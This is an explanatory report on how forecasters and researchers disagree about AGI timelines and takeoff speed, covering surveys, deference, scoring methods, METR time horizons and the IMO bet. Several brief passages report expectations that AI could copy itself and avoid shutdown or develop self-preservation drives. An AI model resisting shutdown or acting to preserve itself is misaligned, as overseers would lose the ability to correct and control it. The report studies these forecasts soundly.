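In August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance of such an acceleration, with effective compute (which combines chips and algorithmic efficiency) growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. His forecast is about automation, which might not cause self-sustaining acceleration, so all these forecasts could be reasonable.

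### Whether measurable skill carries over

AI is improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. A fast takeoff requires similar gains in skills that are harder to measure, such as deciding which research is worth doing or running a company.

Cunningham and colleagues show why AI might get better at improving its own algorithms without having much effect on the economy. Improving algorithms takes only "narrow" skills, while affecting the economy depends on "broad" ones. An AI company could see dramatic progress on algorithms and mathematics while its systems remained mediocre at work that is harder to check.

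Weak spots can also stop progress within AI research. Suppose training requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. A process that already runs at half its theoretical maximum can improve only twofold, however good the AI becomes.

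The best reply is that an AI system working on a narrow task, such as raising a test score, could discover how to learn from far fewer examples and then use that method in many other fields. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that research ideas written by AI were rated highly compared with people's, but Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI had weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

Safety researchers disagree about this too. McLean interviewed 17 of them for the research organisation FAR.AI (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Adam Gleave considered it an open question whether training AI on short tasks, such as solving a textbook problem, would teach it to do long ones, such as writing the textbook. Daniel Filan remembered people thinking that general AI would resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and suspected that they might be making the same mistake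 with language models. Richard Ngo expected AI to be extremely good at short tasks by the time it could work alone for a month, and thought it might have published a lot of theoretical physics before then.

### Whether deployment sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor think a technology can spread no faster than people and institutions can change. Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive, which took decades. Hospitals and banks may need just as long to work out where they can safely rely on AI.

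Some evidence suggests that AI's economic effects have been slow so far. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed over 5,000 executives for a 2026 paper, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Even very capable AI might be awkward to use. Filan imagined Google with an unlimited supply of AI workers as able as human graduates. He doubted that Google could automate itself, because it would soon run short of people to supervise the AI workers, and because a language model can't build phones or maintain servers.

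Kokotajlo and Lifland can accept all this and still expect a fast takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. AI capabilities could then improve rapidly while most offices worked much as before.

But AI companies need money for chips, and if customers adopt AI slowly, revenue may not keep up with the cost. Investors have covered much of the gap so far, but they could stop. Local opposition can also delay data centre construction. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. These limits matter less if AI companies can make rapid progress with the chips they already have, so this dispute depends partly on the dispute about compute.

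### Which history to learn from

People who expect gradual change usually compare AI with earlier inventions. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. One objection is that AI, unlike a tractor, can do research on how to improve the technology. The semiconductor industry weakens that objection, because engineers have long used better chips to design the next ones and have still needed that growing effort.

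Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution suggests a much sharper break from past progress. Christiano objects that evolution did not select for the ability to invent technology, so a small change could release an ability that had never been developed. He thinks AI companies will probably find weaker versions of such an ability first, because they are trying hard to make useful systems. Yudkowsky doubts that human researchers understand intelligence well enough to find every improvement in order. The two bet on how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but one contest isn't enough to show which history is the better guide.

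The choice of comparison also affects what counts as a good argument. Readers of a Forecasting Research Institute study debated whether long chains of reasoning about AI deserve much trust. If an argument has six steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, given the earlier ones, there is only a 26% chance that all six are right. Worried participants in the study applied the same reasoning to humanity's survival, arguing that it also requires many things to go right. Multiplying probabilities doesn't settle whether catastrophe or survival should need the long argument.

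### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of whether better discussion would bring the two sides together. The institute recruited 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. The groups disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

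In April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was not all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

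The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

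A hypothetical example shows how resolving a crux can narrow a disagreement. A concerned expert puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that AI will show a particular dangerous ability by 2030 at 60%. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 35% if AI showed the ability by then and fall to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of the ability at 10%. His estimate of catastrophe would rise to 5.5% or fall to 0.5%. The gap between their estimates is now 24 percentage points, and it would grow to 29.5 if AI showed the ability or shrink to 9.5 if it didn't. If the chance of the ability is 35%, the average of their two probabilities, the expected gap is 16.5 points.

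If the two sides had agreed on how likely the ability was, the crux would not have been expected to narrow the gap, because each person's possible changes average out to their starting estimate. A useful crux therefore has to be a question on which the two sides make different predictions. Few of the study's questions were expected to narrow the gap much. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, two of the most common topics in public debate, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

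Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of such AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so different dates for powerful AI don't seem to have been the main cause either.

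The groups differed much more about what would follow. When asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics mostly expected powerful AI by 2100, at least 350 years earlier. The gap between the groups' displacement dates therefore looks more like a disagreement about takeoff than about timelines, though their median dates for powerful AI could still have differed considerably within the century.

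But the question about displacement is hard to interpret. One reader asked whether following the advice of AI systems that represented people's interests would count as displacement. Two people could expect equally powerful AI and give dates centuries apart because they expected people to use it differently.

The groups' forecasts of risk over the next thousand years were also closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction and a large fall in human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance but spread it over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100.

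The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and each group had only 11 members, so the results don't show how the whole safety community differs from other forecasters. The discussions also predate most of the recent evidence on automated AI research. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later described the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

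### Tools, agents and familiar words

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that tend to go together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. He found two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others exaggerated its risks, and believed people could switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

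The groups also differed on beliefs that affect timelines. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents gave these average ratings:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

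The safety researchers' averages for all nine statements in the survey are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered this part. Most of the safety researchers had also come through the same fellowship in Cambridge. Their answers fit the idea that the safety community has more faith in present methods, but can't establish it. Field also asked for "desired timelines", meaning when people wanted AGI to be built rather than when they expected it.

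Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to say that others exaggerated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation.

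The link could also arise because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents a short text on AI and found no clear change in their views afterwards. A short text may be too little to persuade anyone, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views. Some researchers may not have considered the arguments because they don't know them, but unfamiliarity can't be the only reason people reject them.

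### Seventeen safety researchers

In McLean's interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, people within AI safety also disagreed about these questions. Seven interviewees thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Human-level AI meant a system that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person.

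Four interviewees thought a "hard takeoff" was likely, and one thought it unlikely. McLean used the term to mean AI reaching human level and superintelligence within months, days or even hours of becoming able to do AI research. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that society could go from fairly normal to overrun by superhuman AI in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

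McLean warns that "N respondents held view X" doesn't mean the others disagreed, because not every topic came up in every interview. Someone could report that 4 of the 17 respondents (24%) expected a hard takeoff, or that 4 of the 5 who gave a view (80%) did. If the other 12 had answered, the share could have been anywhere from 24% to 94%.

The 17 interviewees are not a representative sample either. McLean wanted a wide range of opinions, but also chose senior people and people who were easy to reach. Nobody at MIRI was available, so Yudkowsky and Soares's view of takeoff was probably underrepresented, although several interviewees criticised their organisation.

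### What opponents have agreed in writing

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another author of *AI 2027*. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk. Its authors agreed on several forecasts:

- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- AI will soon reach top scores on most existing tests, but may still often fail at mundane tasks.
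- "Strong AGI", roughly AI that can match people at everything, may not arrive this decade.
- Until it does, AI will behave like a normal technology. If companies built and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that today's AI can spread slowly through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI could be different. The two pairs still disagree about how soon anyone could build such a system and whether automated research would greatly speed up the work.

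They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human intentions. They wrote that companies should be more open about what they are building, and that governments need enough expertise to notice if a company is secretly using AI to bring about an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo could support such monitoring because he thinks an explosion is likely within a few years, and Narayanan because it would be a low-effort precaution against something he doubts will happen.

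## Deference and the number of independent opinions

Kokotajlo and Narayanan expect very different futures, so their agreement on monitoring AI companies is stronger evidence for monitoring than it would be if one had taken the idea from the other. Agreement on dates is likewise stronger evidence when forecasters reach it independently. The invented forecaster Chloe trusts Ana, so Chloe's forecast added no evidence to Ana's.

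The Summit survey's 59 answers are good evidence of what those 59 people think, but they may be much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. How much weaker depends on how much the guests relied on one another, on the same reports or on the same few forecasters.

### Impressions and final beliefs

Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) distinguishes two things people might mean by "my view". An independent impression is what someone would believe if they ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy those people seem. It can still be based on other people's arguments. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account what other people believe and how trustworthy they seem.

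The Summit organisers asked for a year without saying whether they wanted impressions or beliefs. Suppose five people have impressions of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2065. They share these dates, and each then forms a belief by moving halfway towards the group's average of 2044. The gap between the earliest and latest dates shrinks from 35 years to 17.5, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A pollster who collected impressions one year and beliefs the next would report a growing consensus. If some respondents gave impressions and others gave beliefs in the same survey, the spread of answers would not measure disagreement in either.

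*EA Concepts* recommends that people in a group discussion share their first impressions even if they have since changed their minds, so that the others get as much information as possible from each person. A pollster could apply this advice by asking respondents for their first impression and then for their current belief.

### Whose forecasts people adopt

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that few people who quote a timeline had worked one out themselves. They might be treating each other's dates as independent opinions when those dates came from the same ten or so people. This could make the community overconfident and lead people who often talk to one another to settle on similar dates for no good reason.

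In October 2022, Clarke and a colleague ran an open survey that asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents could name themselves.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports that the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little, but the same names stayed on top.

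Some of these people's views rest on similar assumptions, so the survey team also grouped the answers into clusters. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need. Another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Kokotajlo had his own. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore have cited little more than one line of argument.

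The clusters may understate how much people defer. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to someone in one of the main clusters.

He was also surprised by how many respondents named themselves, and thought some might have done so because having your own view is "cool". A reader agreed, adding that people might not want to admit, even anonymously, that they don't have one. One LessWrong user who may have given that answer later wrote that their "own" view had partly been confusion, mixed with beliefs picked up from the people around them, and that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than they would have liked.

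The survey had no question about how much weight people gave to each name, so someone who put themselves first and Cotra second might have given her 5% of the weight or 45%. It also gave no standard for how closely a person must check an argument before the conclusion counts as their own. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical even of the two forums' users.

The list of names is also four years old. Scott Alexander now mostly defers to Kokotajlo and Lifland on dates, so someone who adopts his dates today is largely adopting theirs.

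### Counting the independent answers

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Let a person's error be the difference between their date and the true one. Suppose everyone's errors have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two people's errors is r. The mean of n answers then has an error variance of σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n. If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of independent answers, meaning the number that would give an equally precise mean, is therefore

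n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the Summit's 59 answers, this is about 9 if r is 0.1 and about 3 if r is 0.3. The table compares them with the 1,580 answers in AI Impacts' latest survey:

| Average correlation r | 59 answers are worth | 1,580 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent opinions can't rise above 1/r, however many people answer. If the correlation r were 0.1, the 1,580 researchers would provide only about one more independent opinion than the 59 guests.

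These values of r are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, and it can't be measured from a single survey. If all 59 guests gave dates ten years too early for the same reason, their answers would be spread just as widely as if they were right on average. Measuring r takes many forecasts with known outcomes.

*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that averaging more predictions from professional economic forecasters improves accuracy, but with sharply diminishing gains. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

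Errors can also be correlated without deference. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. If most Summit guests relied on the same misleading chart of AI progress, they would all be wrong in the same direction, even if each had studied it alone. An unforeseen war that halted chip production would have the same effect.

*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* explains that a simple average of forecasts also gives too much weight to shared information. Suppose three forecasters have all read a report that points to 2040, and each also has private evidence, pointing to 2028, 2032 and 2036. If each gives the report and their own evidence equal weight, they forecast 2034, 2036 and 2038, which average to 2036. Someone who weighted all four pieces of evidence equally would forecast 2034. The average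 of the three forecasts is two years later because it gives the report half the weight instead of a quarter.

Choosing people who rely on different arguments can therefore help more than choosing more people. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a cluster and 0.1 between clusters, thirty people from one cluster provide as much information as about 3.1 independent answers, while fifteen from each of two clusters provide as much as about 4.5. Inviting people from more clusters to the Summit would probably have made the survey better evidence about AGI, as well as more representative.

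### How a few forecasts spread

A cascade forms when people treat each new forecast as independent evidence, although it already reflects the earlier ones. Suppose one forecaster publishes a date of 2030. Nine others each have an independent impression of 2050. They speak in turn, and each gives the simple average of their own impression and every date they have heard so far.

The second person averages 2030 and 2050 and says 2040. The third averages 2030, 2040 and 2050 and also says 2040, as does everyone after that. The ten public dates, one 2030 and nine 2040s, average 2039, whereas the ten impressions average 2048. Speaking first gives the original forecaster 55% of the weight in the public average instead of 10%. A newcomer would hear no date later than 2040, although nine of the ten people started at 2050.

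Sensible, honest people go wrong in this example because they don't know how much of each date came from earlier speakers. If all ten had written down their impressions before anyone spoke, the cascade would not have formed. The Summit organisers could have taken a similar precaution by closing their survey before sharing the memos.

A person replying to Clarke described a real case of deference from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach some new capability, which he could no longer name. They said they had heard this from smart people they trusted. He asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. As far as he could tell, all the claims came from one source. Hassabis's prediction proved right about a year later, though almost nobody who passed it on could explain the reasons for it.

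People may defer without noticing. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may think they are judging the reasons when they are mostly trusting the speaker. Speakers also tend to repeat arguments that support their own date. Clarke replied that being persuaded by an argument doesn't count as deference. That's true by definition, but two people persuaded by the same selection of arguments will still tend to make the same errors.

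Distrust can produce shared errors too. One commenter worried that when a prominent sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that present methods can't lead to AGI, people in the safety community might respond by moving their AGI forecasts earlier. If many of them do that, their errors become correlated even though none of them trusts the sceptic.

### When deferring makes sense

Deference saves a lot of work. A biosecurity specialist who needs a rough AGI date for a five-year plan would gain little from spending months modeling chip production. Deference can also make individual forecasts more accurate, but it may not improve a survey of those forecasts.

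Suppose a specialist's forecasts are typically off by 8 years (one standard deviation), and 59 newcomers' own forecasts are each typically off by 20 years. A newcomer who copies the specialist cuts their typical error by more than half.

If all 59 copy the specialist, their average is also off by 8 years. If they instead give their own impressions, and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by 2.6 years, because many of the errors cancel out. Deferring would then make each person's answer more accurate but make the survey's average less accurate.

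But newcomers' errors are probably correlated, since they will have read many of the same articles. If the correlation is 0.3, the average of their impressions is typically off by about 11 years, and the survey would be more accurate if they all copied the specialist. Asking newcomers to think for themselves improves the survey only if the correlation is below about 0.15.

People can act on their all-things-considered beliefs and still report their own impressions, so a pollster can ask for both, along with whose forecasts they relied on and how heavily. If Chloe says 2034 and adds that she gave Ana's date of 2035 three quarters of the weight, the pollster can work out that Chloe's own impression was 2031.

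### What people think their peers believe

Deferring to the community requires knowing what it thinks, and many people seem to get this wrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of about 125 AI alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. Respondents rated their agreement with statements of the form "I think X", and later with "I think the community believes X".

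Most of them did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their peers did. They were much better at predicting which research directions their peers would find promising.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also reports a survey of about 250 people active in other parts of effective altruism. They overestimated how promising the movement considers work on existential risk, including risk from AI. Their predictions averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale, while their own ratings averaged 3.84. Rob Bensinger made a similar mistake. He predicted that over 80% of researchers at certain organisations would put one kind of AI risk above 10%, but about 58% did in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*.

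One possible explanation is that people who expect AGI soon talk about it more. In written comments, some alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. A reader who gave up on the survey partway through guessed that busy senior researchers would have done the same. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. This suggests that most were active in the field, but doesn't show whether they were senior.

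The wording may have contributed too. A researcher who gave AGI a 40% chance within five years would probably disagree that she expected it by then. But she might still say that the community expects it, if she thought of her peers as people who take that 40% seriously.

A survey on a different subject shows how much the question can matter. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers when AI would be able to have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain, and what they expected their peers' median answer to be (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

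| Question | Actual median | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 50% |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |

Researchers who had to predict a probability thought their peers expected such AI much sooner than those peers actually did, while researchers who had to predict a year got it exactly right. Dreksler and colleagues can't say whether the form of the question caused the difference. Some people may have written 50% because they had no idea. AE Studio used only one form of its question about AGI, so its result could also be partly an artefact of the question's form.

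If the misperception is real, deference could move researchers' own views towards what they wrongly think their peers believe. Suppose alignment researchers have a median date of 2035 but think their peers' median is 2029. If each moves a third of the way towards 2029, the median becomes 2033. Researchers who still guess 2029 in the next survey would then be off by four years instead of six, and would appear to have become better at predicting one another.

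## Forecasts checked against events

Getting better at predicting one another would not make researchers better at predicting AI. Nobody can yet say which group is good at predicting when AGI will arrive, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Forecasts have been scored only on nearer and smaller milestones, where neither those who expect AGI early nor those who expect it late have clearly done better.

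### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Ana gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, and Ben gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive by then, Ana scores 0.25² = 0.06 and Ben scores 0.02² = 0.0004, where lower is better. If it does, Ana scores 0.75² = 0.56 and Ben scores 0.98² = 0.96. Even if Ana's 25% is exactly right, Ben has a 75% chance of getting the better score, so comparing forecasters reliably takes many questions.

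A good record of predicting test scores a year ahead is also only indirect evidence that a forecaster is right about AGI, because AGI dates also depend on how long the trend will last and how well high scores carry over to real work. Epoch AI calls the second question a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Both could predict every 2027 score perfectly and still give AGI dates many years apart.

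### Tasks that AI researchers dated in 2016

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI respondents on 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. He took their median answers for when each task would become feasible and judged which ones AI developers had publicly achieved by February 2023. He counted ten, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He then tested whether earlier or later dates would have done better:

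| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Overall, the researchers' forecasts were therefore not clearly too early or too late. But someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well. The researchers were good at predicting how many tasks AI would master, but much worse at identifying them.

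Levermore acknowledges that his method is part of the problem. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he used 10% as their forecast for five and a half years. He scored 24 tasks as having a 10% chance, and the six of those that happened account for about 70% of the total error. His judgements were also somewhat subjective, and he thought the true number of achieved tasks could be anywhere from seven to fifteen.

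AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly than they expected in games and robotics. This difference matters for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because its date depends on the slowest skills.

In the same survey, the forecast date for HLMI was 2061, and by December 2024 the profession's forecast had moved to 2042. At least one of those dates must be badly wrong, so fair accuracy in forecasting tasks five years ahead didn't guarantee a good forecast for HLMI. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

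He scored only the respondents who had named years. The others had given probabilities for ten years ahead, which nobody could check until 2026.

The choice of questions can change a group's score too. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and reports that the site's users clearly beat simple baselines. It is partly a response to an earlier analysis that used a small subset of the questions and found a score of 0.237, barely better than always predicting 50%.

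### What 421 people expected of 2025

Epoch AI described the short-timeline respondents to a forecasting survey as fairly typical of AI safety. The website AI Digest ran the survey, recruiting 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to predict AI's progress during 2025. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

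| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
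| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. They did worse on the other questions, expecting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

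Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did.

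Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The difference in the two groups' accuracy was not statistically significant. The early group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the later group's 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

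The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.24 for the later group's advantage. This is good evidence against a large difference in the groups' performance on these questions, but it can't show that they were equally skilled. The forecasters were also all scored on the same five outcomes in the same year. One more strong model released that December could have favoured the whole early group, and the significance test doesn't account for luck that affects a whole group at once.

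Someone who expects HLMI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2045 can make the same forecast for next December, so the tie doesn't mean that HLMI is as likely by 2030 as after it. The tie mainly weakens the claims that people who expect HLMI early are carried away by hype and that people who expect it later haven't noticed how fast AI is improving.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project made more specific forecasts than most of the community and checked them itself. According to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into a year would take about eighteen months.

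OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, and the graders said in a later reply on Second Thoughts that it had since moved further ahead. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The authors had also imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimate that the real leader is at most two months ahead.

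The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. The paper averages within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The paper favors the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it treats as less informative than predictions about what AI can do.

Two other details make the grade less certain:

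- METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the group's model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.
- The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025. AI Futures Project later lowered that starting estimate, after a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Much of the apparent shortfall in this category comes from the correction and not from slow progress during the year.

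If the rest of the scenario also ran at 65% speed, the takeoff it places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Even this delayed takeoff would begin before the dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland then held as their medians for full coding automation.

Progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* described, so a reader who planned around its dates would have been too early. This doesn't show that its authors' probabilities were wrong. The scenario was one path without probabilities attached, so it can't be given a Brier score, and Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when he published it was 2028.

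### Forecasting the length of tasks

METR's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

In an informal poll in late 2025, METR staff estimated how high the best AI time horizon would be by the end of 2026, assuming METR still published a comparable measure. On average, they gave a 68% probability that it would exceed 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% probability that it would exceed 32 hours (10 respondents). One reader pointed out that these forecasts were well above trend, since the best published result at the time was 2 hours and 42 minutes.

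In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The more likely outcome in the poll had therefore probably happened already, seven months before the deadline. METR can't confirm how far the horizon exceeds 16 hours, because it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. For the same reason, METR may not have a comparable figure at the end of the year, which was a condition of the poll.

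Even METR's staff may have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one of them guesses that the true time horizon will be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, though it may not be measurable.

The LEAP experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 used a harder version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. Recent estimates of the doubling time are three to four months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. More than four fifths of the forecast increase had therefore happened in under three weeks. In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent results on such tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating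 progress.

METR's staff seem to have anticipated the increase earlier. Mythos's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon, so the LEAP experts' 3.4 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 17 hours or more, and the 50% horizon is what METR's staff forecast. The staff had expected about that much several months before the panel did. This favours people who work closely with new models, but the evidence is limited to a dozen people and one number.

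### Gold at the Olympiad

As part of their dispute over takeoff speed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet publicly on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with credibility rather than money at stake. Christiano recorded their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022. He gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

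Christiano and Yudkowsky described the terms of the bet slightly differently. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest and working within its time limits, while Yudkowsky had talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later wrote on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that he would have given about a 10% chance for the later deadline.

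In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved all but the last and hardest of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president confirming Google's score, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

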